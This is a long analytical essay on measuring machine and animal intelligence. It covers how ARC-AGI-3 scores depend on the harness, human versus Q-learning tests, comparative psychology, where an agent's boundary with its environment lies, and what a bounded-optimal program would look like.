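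OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and developers can prepare for public games. But preparation alone would not easily explain the difference, because the same model played the same games under both conditions.

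The foundation found an even larger effect when it tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives scores of 62.7% with a Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, provides all the information needed to solve each game, and carries forward the visible notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it gets long.

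The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter added between 35.9 and 80.5 points. It also cost less at every level, presumably because a model that retains its conclusions doesn't have to derive them again.

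If we treat the six settings as six agents, the harness affects their ranking too. Low effort comes last with the Standard harness, well behind no effort, but no effort comes last with the Provider Adapter. The gap with the Provider Adapter is only 1.3 points and may be due to chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of an average. The evidence is stronger that the harness determines how much reasoning effort matters, because the scores range over 45 points with one harness and about 3 with the other.

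Neither harness gives the model hints about the games, but they differ in how much of its earlier thinking the model still has when it chooses its next action. One could argue that the Provider Adapter only restores a part of the agent that the Standard harness removes. People who take the test don't lose their train of thought after every move, and the foundation's policy is to give people and AI systems the same procedure as far as possible. On this view, 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do.

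The main argument for the Standard harness is that it is the same for all models and leaves each one to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, preserves hidden reasoning that nobody outside the model's developer can inspect. The adapter is easy to switch on, but compaction itself is not simple, because a good summary has to keep whatever will matter later in the game. The adapter does well on the first requirement because OpenAI already used preserved reasoning and compaction in its ordinary products. It fails the third by design, since every developer may have a different adapter.

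ARC Prize now reports both scores, which seems right, because they measure different things and mixing them would be a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Its lead is still very large, but if the two models had been closer, the mismatch could have put the wrong one first.

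These results also weaken a conclusion the foundation drew in the spring, when it took the 97.1% score as evidence that the format in which models receive and send information was not what limited them. That may be true of how the grids are written as text. But if the format includes what the model can remember between turns, it limited the models a great deal.

A more powerful harness let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze-like game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no such tools.

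### People and a simple algorithm on the same test

The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 depends on the assumption that coloured grids for people and text for models are equivalent. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried to design equivalent interfaces. They gave an abstract test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, the standard method also used in Legg and Veness's test.

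Each exercise took place on a network of three to nine cells connected by actions. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones, and the player had to find out which was which. A player who moved at random would average 0. There were seven exercises of 20 to 80 steps each, for a total of 350 steps.

Q-learning received a description of what each cell contained. People saw coloured squares on a screen and clicked the one they wanted to enter. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted the symbols to have no meaning for people, so they didn't mark Evil with a skull and crossbones. They also wanted the actions and rewards to be easy to understand, because extra mental effort would have favoured the algorithm.

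People averaged 0.237 per step and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show they were equally good, because the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from people being ahead by about 0.05 to Q-learning being ahead by about 0.09. Both did worse when the patterns of Good and Evil were harder to compress, but the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

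Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't regard Q-learning as very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to measure the real difference between it and people. They mainly blamed the distribution of environments, because simple patterns had most of the weight and even the complex environments left little room for rich interaction. This explanation is plausible, since people's ability to use language, cooperate and build on earlier knowledge gave them almost no advantage in the test.

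The interfaces and preparation may have mattered as well. The researchers chose Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations, each on 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, while people got a page of instructions. But people could carry what they had learned from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning started afresh. The screen also showed a positive reward as an upward arrow in a green circle and a negative one as a downward arrow in a red circle, which is only easy to read for someone who already associates green and "up" with success. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to avoid such conventions. But if the researchers had used meaningless symbols for rewards too, people would have had to learn what the algorithm received as plain numbers, so it's hard to say which version would have been neutral.

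### Perception, movement and motivation in animals

Psychologists who compare species can't avoid this problem, because species have different bodies. A goldfish, for example, has no hands. In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman introduced the term "contextual variable" for anything other than ability that might explain why one species does worse than another. His examples were a task's sensory and motor demands, the animal's hunger, and how attractive it finds the reward.

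Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, argued that experimenters can't remove these differences by treating both species identically. There is no sense, for example, in which a rat and a goldfish can be equally hungry. He recommended Bitterman's remedy, systematic variation. If a species fails a food-rewarded task, the experimenter repeats the task at many levels of hunger. If the species fails at every level, while another succeeds across a wide range, hunger is probably not the explanation. The experimenter then does the same for the other variables. This is a lot of work, and Macphail found that researchers had rarely done it.

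One example involves a maze with several arms that contain food. An efficient animal visits each arm only once. In 1981, pigeons did much worse at this than rats, and the researchers concluded that pigeons had a poor memory for places. Four years later, another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the rats in the first study.

In another case, the result depended on the output channel. Rats that had been running for 256 food pellets slowed down sharply when the reward fell to 16, and ended up slower than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 didn't slow down at all. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and goldfish don't. Yet when the reward was a sugar solution that became weaker, rats showed the effect in their drinking and bar pressing but not in their running speed. An experimenter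 who tested rats with sugar solution only in a runway could have concluded that they don't form expectations either. Bitterman later found that goldfish can learn to associate one stimulus with another, which he had thought they couldn't do.

In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, in either kind or degree. He suggested that people may owe their superiority entirely to an innate ability to acquire language. He called the proposal the null hypothesis, and held that researchers should accept it until they could show that some species consistently fails a task under varied conditions. A chimpanzee's success at a task, for example, doesn't show that an untested pigeon would fail it.

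Most of the published responses were hostile. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that one pair of commentators called the null hypothesis an epitaph for the study of animal cognition. A more serious objection is that the hypothesis may be impossible to refute. As Macphail admitted, there is no complete list of contextual variables, so a defender can always suggest that the right conditions haven't been tried. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is otherwise fairly sympathetic, acknowledges this problem.

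Other researchers think the evidence already counts against Macphail. In *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) argue from work on birds that intelligence varies between species, and that some intelligent behaviour involves more than learning by association. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a difference between primates and pigeons in sorting pictures into categories. Primates learn faster when a single visible feature determines the category and the rest can be ignored, but pigeons don't.

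Macphail was right that failure under one set of conditions is weak evidence of a lack of ability. His null hypothesis, that species are equal, is much harder to defend. If contextual variables are as troublesome as he says, experiments will often miss real differences, so the lack of proven differences is also weak evidence for his hypothesis. Likewise, the test comparing 20 people with Q-learning found no significant difference, even though its designers were confident that there was one.

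In *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, Colombo and Scarf (2020) agree with Macphail that species don't differ in kind, but propose that species differ in how carefully an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before an ability appears.

The main example is a matching task. The animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose the circle over another shape. It could do this by understanding that the two must match, or by memorising the correct side for every possible layout. To find out which, researchers switch to new shapes or colours, where memorised layouts don't help. Monkeys pass this test after training in which they touch the sample once and see only two different stimuli. Pigeons trained the same way fail, but they do as well as the monkeys if they have to peck the sample 20 times and train with three stimuli.

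Colombo and Scarf explain that the 20 pecks force the pigeon to treat the sample as separate from the choices, and that the third stimulus makes memorising the layouts less attractive by raising their number from 4 to 12. These are in effect changes to an adapter, so we have to ask whether the adapter explains the pigeons' success. It steered them away from memorising and towards matching, but it couldn't have given them the correct answers for the new stimuli, so their success there is good evidence that they can learn to match. The pigeons and monkeys also failed in the same way on a harder version, in which both new stimuli were shapes.

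We could use this idea to rank agents in general by how much help they need from an adapter to reach a given score, with those that need less ranked higher. By this standard, monkeys do better than pigeons at matching, even though their final scores are the same, and Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the amount of help an agent needs depends on the procedure the experimenter starts with. The procedure with one touch and two stimuli happens to suit monkeys. If researchers had started with one that suited pigeons, the monkeys might have needed the adjustments instead. Counting adjustments therefore requires a standard starting procedure, much as Legg and Hutter's measure requires a reference machine.

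## Where the agent ends and its surroundings begin

An adapter can count as part of the agent or part of the task, and the score is the same either way. Most formal measures fix the boundary between the two in advance. Legg and Hutter's measure assumes a single, fixed boundary between agent and environment that only actions, observations and rewards cross. Real machines can violate each of these assumptions.

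### Heat, memory and new sensors

Suppose a computer plays poker, and its program calculates for longer when it holds a strong hand. The processor then runs hotter, so an opponent with a thermometer knows when to fold. A second program makes the same choices but fills its spare time with pointless arithmetic, which keeps the temperature constant. The second program would win more money against this opponent, but the two have the same policy, so they get the same score in every environment that Legg and Hutter consider.

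*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) partly fixes this by allowing an environment to simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would do in other situations. In one game, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and the agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. In the other rounds, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed a button had there been one, and otherwise gains 1. Always pushing earns −0.5 per round on average, and never pushing earns +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps.

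Legg and Hutter's sum also works for these environments, so it still ranks agents. It can even give different scores to two agents that always behave identically, if they would act differently after a history that never occurs. But the rewards depend only on the agent's policy, not on how a program computes it, so the two poker programs still get the same score.

A different problem arises when something else can alter a machine's memory. Suppose a player in the Two Coins Game keeps running totals of the results, and someone changes the totals overnight. The player may guess differently after the same history of observations, so no single policy describes what it does. An agent that ignores this possibility will also plan badly. AIXI can model worlds in which rewards stop after a hammer hits its computer, but not worlds in which the blow changes how it chooses.

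Suppose a machine with one light sensor builds a camera and wires it to its processor. The machine now has a new interface, so its scores before and after the change are sums over different sets of environments. If the camera instead flashed its results at the old light sensor, the interface would stay the same and the camera would be a tool in the environment, even though the machine might see equally well.

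Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. They call this view Cartesian dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. This view also prevents AIXI from correctly modelling a world that contains another AIXI. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and an environment that contains AIXI is not one of them.

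The most direct remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, and prove that its predictions can fail even in an environment that repeats each action back to it. For certain sequences of actions, which no program could produce, the predictor never becomes permanently confident of the pattern. This failure is possible only because the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 ensures that the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment.

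Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave in practice, because the proofs let an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose the harmful ones. The change affects the agent's beliefs, not its scoring. Histories still consist of actions and observations, so the old measures can compare joint AIXI with other agents, and they still don't account for heat or new sensors.

### When the environment runs the agent

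*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary in two steps. The first step moves the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can then change both, but a separate computer with unlimited computing power still runs the program. In the second step, the environment runs the program instead, so the agent has only as much time and memory as its surroundings provide.

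Let π₁ be the agent's initial program, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be what the environment turns it into. The value of what has happened before step t is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

where the sum runs over everything that πₜ could be. The environment ρ gives the probability of each possibility, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t, with all the weights adding up to 1. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁). Orseau and Ring describe l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. It limits only the first step, and the agent may grow afterwards.

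This formula has no actions or observations. One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their eight neighbours. The agent is a pattern of cells that gets a utility of 1 for each step that a part called its heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may destroy the heart. Suppose that ten steps count equally and that there is a 50% chance of a glider hitting the heart at the fourth step. A pattern that stays put survives either three steps or ten, so its value is 0.65, while one that always moves out of the way in time has a value of 1.

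This lets us compare any two initial programs of permitted length, including ones that will build different sensors for themselves. But it doesn't separate the agent's contribution from its surroundings' contribution. A program that persuades a passer-by to protect it can score as well as one that protects itself. Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary may blur or disappear after the first step, and that πₜ may be only a window onto the part of the world that determines the utility.

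Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. I think their doubt is justified if we want to explain which abilities make one agent better than another. The formula is more useful for a programmer deciding which program to start, since they will care about everything that happens afterward.

### Software and the machine that interprets it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to treating intelligence as a property of software. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the machine that interprets it, and f₃ the environment in which it succeeds or fails. The result is f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about f₁ alone leaves out the machine and the environment, either of which can change the result. Bennett calls this mistake computational dualism. Descartes thought that the pineal gland connected the mind to the body, and in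 Bennett's view AI researchers have given the same role to a Turing machine.

One chess program might divide its work among thousands of processors, while another works through one position at a time. The first could beat the second on a machine with thousands of processors and lose to it on a machine with one.

Bennett is right that a comparison of programs has to specify the machine that runs them, as Russell and Subramanian's distinction between program and architecture implies. But he supports this with Leike and Hutter's results about AIXI, which concern a different machine. Their reference machine is used to measure the simplicity of environments, not to run the agent. Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine, but it does not leave out the agent's hardware, because it applies to policies, and a policy already combines the effects of a program and its hardware.

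Bennett's alternative starts with the possible states of the whole environment. A body provides a finite vocabulary of statements that can be true or false of those states. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct, and a policy is a constraint on outputs. Bennett recommends the weakest policy that fits the examples, the one that rules out the least. If a red key has opened a door at noon, the policy "use the red key" is weaker than "use the red key at noon", and only the weaker policy will help in the evening.

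He proves that weakness is the best guide to which policies will generalise, given a fixed vocabulary and equal weight on every task. He argues that unequal weights would imply that the environment favours some goals over others. However, equal weights are still a choice, and changing the vocabulary changes which tasks exist, so his upper limit on intelligence is objective only relative to those choices.

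In a later survey, *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) says that one system is more adaptable than another if it completes all the same tasks and more. This is a form of dominance, applied to systems whose bodies, surroundings and goals all help to define the tasks. It therefore needs no task weights, but it can't rank the chess engine against the generalist.

### Intelligence as a property of an agent in a context

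Barack and Jaegle go further and argue that the agent is not what has the intelligence. Their argument uses the idea of a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. It runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully.
2. If something has a disposition, there is a true statement about what it would do. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it.
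3. A system can't have a disposition and also, just by being what it is, prevent that disposition from ever showing. If it seems to, either it lacks the disposition or we have identified the wrong system.
4. Agents generally can't perform tasks without suitable surroundings.
5. The disposition therefore belongs to a larger system, made up of the agent and the relevant parts of its context.

Their simplest illustration is a battery, a wire and a socket. Together they will light a bulb that someone screws in, but not if any of the three is missing, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the three as a whole.

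Barack and Jaegle apply the same reasoning to three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto eventually reaches a museum in Manhattan because the regular street grid limits where he can go. Notto carries a notebook of directions and gets there more reliably. Wotto loses his phone in the woods and can't find his car. They conclude that the notebook and the street grid are parts of the systems that navigate.

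The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is doubtful. "If Otto were in Manhattan, he would find the museum" is true of Otto, with Manhattan as a condition under which his disposition shows. The bulb has the same role in the electrical example, since the system that lights bulbs doesn't include one. The argument needs a reason to count the streets as part of the system but not the bulb.

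Barack and Jaegle consider a similar objection. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. They reply that anything needed across many types of task, such as the oxygen Otto breathes, should count as an external condition, while a notebook of directions is more specific and so belongs to the system. They admit that this rule won't settle every case. The rule also seems to exclude language, which people use in a very wide range of tasks, although they say language can form part of an agent's context.

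They draw three conclusions from their thesis:

- **Intelligence is context-bound.** "A is intelligent" is short for "A is intelligent in context X", and the same agent may be hopeless in context Y.
- **Intelligence is task-particular.** Changing the context can change the task. A maths exam with a calculator requires different skills from the same exam without one.
- **Intelligence is incommensurable.** Any measure is relative to an agent and its context, so there is no single scale for all agents.

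To illustrate the difficulty, they imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who presses buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with far less effort, but Fred has mastered one of the hardest skills of his time. Raising both from infancy in George's world wouldn't settle who is more intelligent, because the traits that helped Fred in his own time, such as submission to a strict master, might not help him there.

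These conclusions still allow many comparisons. Barack and Jaegle agree that Otto does better with a notebook than without one, given a measure of success at navigation. Researchers can also compare different agents on one task in one context, or combine results from several tasks if they state the weights. The thesis does rule out a ranking that holds regardless of task and context.

With a fixed boundary, we can describe the same facts without calling the notebook intelligent. The man is the agent, and Manhattan with a notebook and Manhattan without one are two environments. His scores can differ greatly between them even though his policy is the same. If he ignores the notebook while another man uses it well, the difference between their policies explains the difference between their scores.

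### Many ways to divide one world

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) study what happens when we move the boundary between an agent and its environment, rather than looking for the correct one. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of acts available to the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a rule that gives an outcome a · e for each act a and state e. We can write it as a table with acts as rows and states as columns.

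Suppose a quiz contestant may answer a question or pass. Passing earns 0.5. Answering earns 1, unless the question is hard and the contestant's calculator has a flat battery, in which case it earns 0. If the contestant is the agent and the calculator belongs to the environment, the frame is:

| | Easy, charged | Easy, flat | Hard, charged | Hard, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
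| Pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent is the contestant together with the calculator, and so controls whether the battery is charged, the frame is:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, charged | 1 | 1 |
| Answer, flat | 1 | 0 |
| Pass, charged | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass, flat | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both tables describe the same eight combinations of choice, battery and question. The agent in the first can guarantee only 0.5, while the agent in the second can guarantee 1. The last two rows of the second table are identical, so Garrabrant and colleagues would normally treat them as one act.

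They relate frames by means of morphisms. A morphism from one frame to another matches each act a in the first with an act g(a) in the second, and each state f of the second environment with a state h(f) of the first. Writing ⋆ for the second frame's rule, the outcomes must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

The map g adds "charged" to each of the contestant's acts, and h adds "charged" to each kind of question. Whenever a morphism runs from one frame to another, the agent in the target frame can guarantee any result that the agent in the source frame can. No morphism runs from the second frame to the first, because if one did, the contestant alone could guarantee 1.

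Frames therefore let us precisely compare what agents can bring about, even when the boundaries differ. The comparison covers the agents' options but not their intelligence, because a frame doesn't specify how an agent chooses. A foolish contestant with a charged calculator has the same options as a clever one. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver who discovers a fast country road with a good view gains an option without becoming any better at choosing between routes.

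Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency, and claim that each requires a choice:

- **A boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
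- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C behaves as if that were its goal, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but it always gives the same response to the same input. Whether that counts as adapting depends on which changes we decide to count.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective, so it can't be an objective feature of a system. That doesn't follow, because a train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people can measure it and agree on it once they choose a frame. A better objection to this comparison is that physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have no such rules and acknowledge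 that they haven't yet defined their frames mathematically.

They also leave open how intelligence relates to agency. Their argument is compatible with ranking two agents within one agreed frame. But if one researcher counts the stick as part of the agent and another doesn't, the two scores may describe different agents.

### Would a billion dollars raise the score?

The boundary is fixed so that some things that help an agent succeed don't count as intelligence. If they all counted, people would become more intelligent by inheriting money, buying a ladder or lifting weights.

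Participants in an online forum disagreed about where to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings under Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence. One pointed out that a billion dollars would greatly increase someone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, although nobody would call that an increase in intelligence. Another replied that the money is part of the state of the world, and that a Legg-Hutter score measures only what the agent brings to every environment.

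The formula supports the reply. Suppose two environments are alike except that the player starts poor in one and rich in the other. An ordinary investor scores 0.3 when poor and 0.8 when rich, while a shrewder one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The ordinary investor does better when rich than the shrewder one does when poor, but Υ includes both environments for both investors. If the environments have equal weight, the ordinary investor averages 0.55 and the shrewder one 0.70. Giving either investor money would not change these averages.

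A password to a bank account is a harder case, because an agent's program can contain it. The password would raise the agent's score in any environment where the account exists. But if the password is 60 random bits, specifying such an environment takes about 60 extra bits, which reduces the environment's weight by a factor of about 10¹⁸, so with an ordinary reference machine the password makes almost no difference to the agent's overall score.

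The first participant answered that strength and charisma seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body. Formally, whether strength counts depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent's action is a nerve signal, its muscles belong to the environment, and strength doesn't count. If the action is lifting a weight, strength determines which actions are available. Charisma depends partly on choosing the right words, which belongs to the policy, and partly on appearance. The critic was therefore right that the informal definition needs an extra assumption, which the formula supplies, as the defender said.

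Money spent on the agent itself can still raise the score of its policy. A billion dollars' worth of processors, for example, could let a program choose better actions. Comparing programs on fixed hardware removes this advantage. But if the agent reached the same processors in a rented data centre through its ordinary channels, they would count as part of the environment. The same purchase can therefore count as intelligence or as wealth, depending on how the owner connects it to the agent.

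We can usefully treat the boundary as an approximation. *Agency in Physics* (2020) describes an agent as the system whose physical links an account leaves out. For example, a physicist can say that someone freely pushes a piston and compresses a gas, without tracing what caused the push. The gas would behave the same way if wind had moved the piston. The approximation is good when the omitted links don't affect the result.

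*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for treating an agent simulated inside a world such as the Game of Life as separate from its environment. The agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy interacting with an environment if the cells that can influence its internal state over some number of steps are exactly its input cells. In the Game of Life, the next state of a block of three by three cells depends on the block and the 16 cells around it, and its state after two steps depends on the block and 40 surrounding cells. Counting every outside influence as an input would meet the condition, but then even damage to the agent's memory, such as a hammer blow, would count as an observation.

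An examiner can often improve the approximation. Insulating the poker computer would make the thermometer useless, and locking the computer away would protect its memory. The machine that builds a camera is harder to deal with. The examiner could keep the interface fixed by forbidding new sensors, but the test would then not measure the machine's ability to improve its own senses.

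## What the best program for a fixed machine would look like

Once the examiner has fixed the channels and locked the computer away, Wyeth's "most intelligent agent" is what Russell and Subramanian call bounded-optimal. Let L(M) be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let E be a set of environments with a probability for each. A program l running on M then has an expected score V(l, M, E), and the bounded-optimal program is

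l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

Usually, no program on M can produce the best possible policy's actions in time, so Russell and Subramanian look for the best program instead of the best policy.

A fixed machine always has a best program, because its limited memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. With 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits, there are 2 to the power 2²⁶ of them, a number with about 20 million digits. Without a fixed machine, there may be no best program. Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) mentions Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster.

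### How the answer changes with the machine and the task

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with three rules for choosing an action. A quick rule takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, a medium rule takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and a slow rule takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. An action after the deadline earns nothing. The best choice depends on both the deadline and the speed of the machine:

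| Deadline | Best rule on the original machine | Best rule on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Quick (0.2) | Medium (0.5) |
| 6 seconds | Medium (0.5) | Slow (0.7) |
| 8 seconds | Slow (0.7) | Slow (0.7) |
| Equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | Medium (0.25) | Slow (0.455) |

In the last row, the medium rule finishes in time on half of occasions on the original machine, so it earns 0.25. The slow rule finishes in time on only 30% of them and earns 0.21. Doubling the machine's speed raises that 30% to 65%, which puts the slow rule ahead.

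A program can also run several rules in turn and act on the best one that has finished. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads addresses on letters, which arrive at unpredictable intervals. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

Sanmay Das points out two difficulties with bounded optimality as a goal for designers. Somebody has to decide which problems to expect, and even then, finding the best program is usually intractable. We can still ask what the best program would look like.

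### What "white noise" could mean

Wyeth claimed that the best program's source code is "indistinguishable from white noise". On a strict reading, no program much shorter than the source code can print it. On a weaker reading, the code may have a short description, but nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could distinguish it from random bits.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain why these differ. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string. If a widely held conjecture is right, no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the output from coin tosses. Yet the generator and the seed together give a short description of the string.

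The same thing can happen to a best program. Suppose each question asks for one of the first million binary digits of √2 and must be answered within a second. If the machine has plenty of memory but is too slow to calculate the digits, its best program is a table of them. The table would pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, but a few lines of code could print it.

### The case for noise

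The best argument for Wyeth's claim is that redundancy wastes memory. Suppose a program fills a million bits, and a short routine could rebuild it from 900,000 bits without slowing the machine down. Storing the compressed version would free almost 100,000 bits. If any use of those bits would raise the score, the original program wasn't the best. The best program therefore has no redundancy that the machine could remove without slowing down, unless the freed memory couldn't be used to raise the score.

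For example, suppose a quiz has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers came from coin tosses, and the machine has 500 bits to store them in. If it stores half the answers and guesses the rest, it gets 75% right on average. A code in which each stored bit affects many answers can score close to 89%, which is the limit set by information theory. The better program is harder to read, because no single bit is the answer to any question.

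Wyeth also cites a theorem from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) about programs that predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg proves that any predictor that can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited time and data.

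The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts:

1. Ask the predictor for its first prediction, and make the first bit the other one.
2. Show the predictor that bit, ask for its next prediction, and again choose the other bit.
3. Continue in this way forever.

A program can run the predictor and flip each answer, generating a sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor has a complexity of 300 bits and the extra instructions take 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 350 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about 950 bits.

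Legg also shows that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough. It stores one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits until the stored number of them have printed far enough. It then stops waiting for the others and copies one that agrees with the sequence so far. For n = 1,000, the count takes about 1,020 bits to store. By the theorem, a much shorter program can't do the job, so the count must be almost incompressible, and at least this part of the predictor would look like noise.

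The theorem extends to agents that act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. Legg also proves that any given system of axioms has a complexity limit. For any level n above that limit, nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. This gives some support to Wyeth's claim that the best agent's thinking would be unintelligible, although people could still understand much about a predictor without proving that it learns every such sequence.

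The theorem is harder to apply to l*. Legg requires success on every sequence up to some complexity, while l* only needs the best average over E. If the sequence that a predictor fails on has a probability of one in a billion, the failure barely lowers its average.

The sequences that require complex predictors also take extremely long to compute. Legg shows that one small predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. That allows about a billion steps for the 30th bit and 10³⁰ for the 100th, so it covers practically any sequence that a real process could produce. But after 100 bits, the predictor has to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, which no real machine could do. A real machine's best program might therefore need to be long, so that it can store knowledge that a faster machine could work out. That knowledge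 may still be as compressible as the digits of √2.

### When bits are left over

The argument from wasted memory assumes that another bit is always useful, which is false for an easy set of tasks. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, a program that always guesses 1 has the highest possible expected score. If it takes 100 bits, the remaining 67 million bits of an 8-megabyte memory can contain anything. If they are all zeros, the program is still optimal but looks nothing like noise.

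Filling the remaining bits at random gives an equally good program, and there are far more ways to do that. Few long strings are compressible, so fewer than about one in a million of the programs that begin with those 100 bits can be shortened by more than 120 bits. Almost all of these best programs would therefore look random, but only because of the filler.

Even the working part of a program may be easy to recognise, because the machine has to be able to run it. Suppose each instruction takes 8 bits, and only 200 of the 256 possible codes are valid. In a string of coin tosses, about 22% of the codes would be invalid, so anyone with a list of the valid codes could tell the program from noise. Compressing the instructions could save about 4% of the space, but the machine would need time and working memory to unpack them, so the best program may leave them uncompressed. Stored data, such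 as the quiz answers, is more likely to look random.

### The best program has a short description

A more general objection applies even when every bit is useful. If a computer can calculate every program's score exactly, a short program could list all programs of length n, simulate each one on M in every environment in E, and print the one with the highest score, choosing the first in alphabetical order if several tied.

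This procedure is itself a description of l*. If specifying M and E takes 10,000 bits and the search takes another 1,000, then l* has a complexity of little more than 11,000 bits, even if it is 67 million bits long. More than 99.9% of it is redundant. The search would take unimaginably long, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length. In general,

K(l*) ≤ K(M) + K(E) + K(n) + a constant

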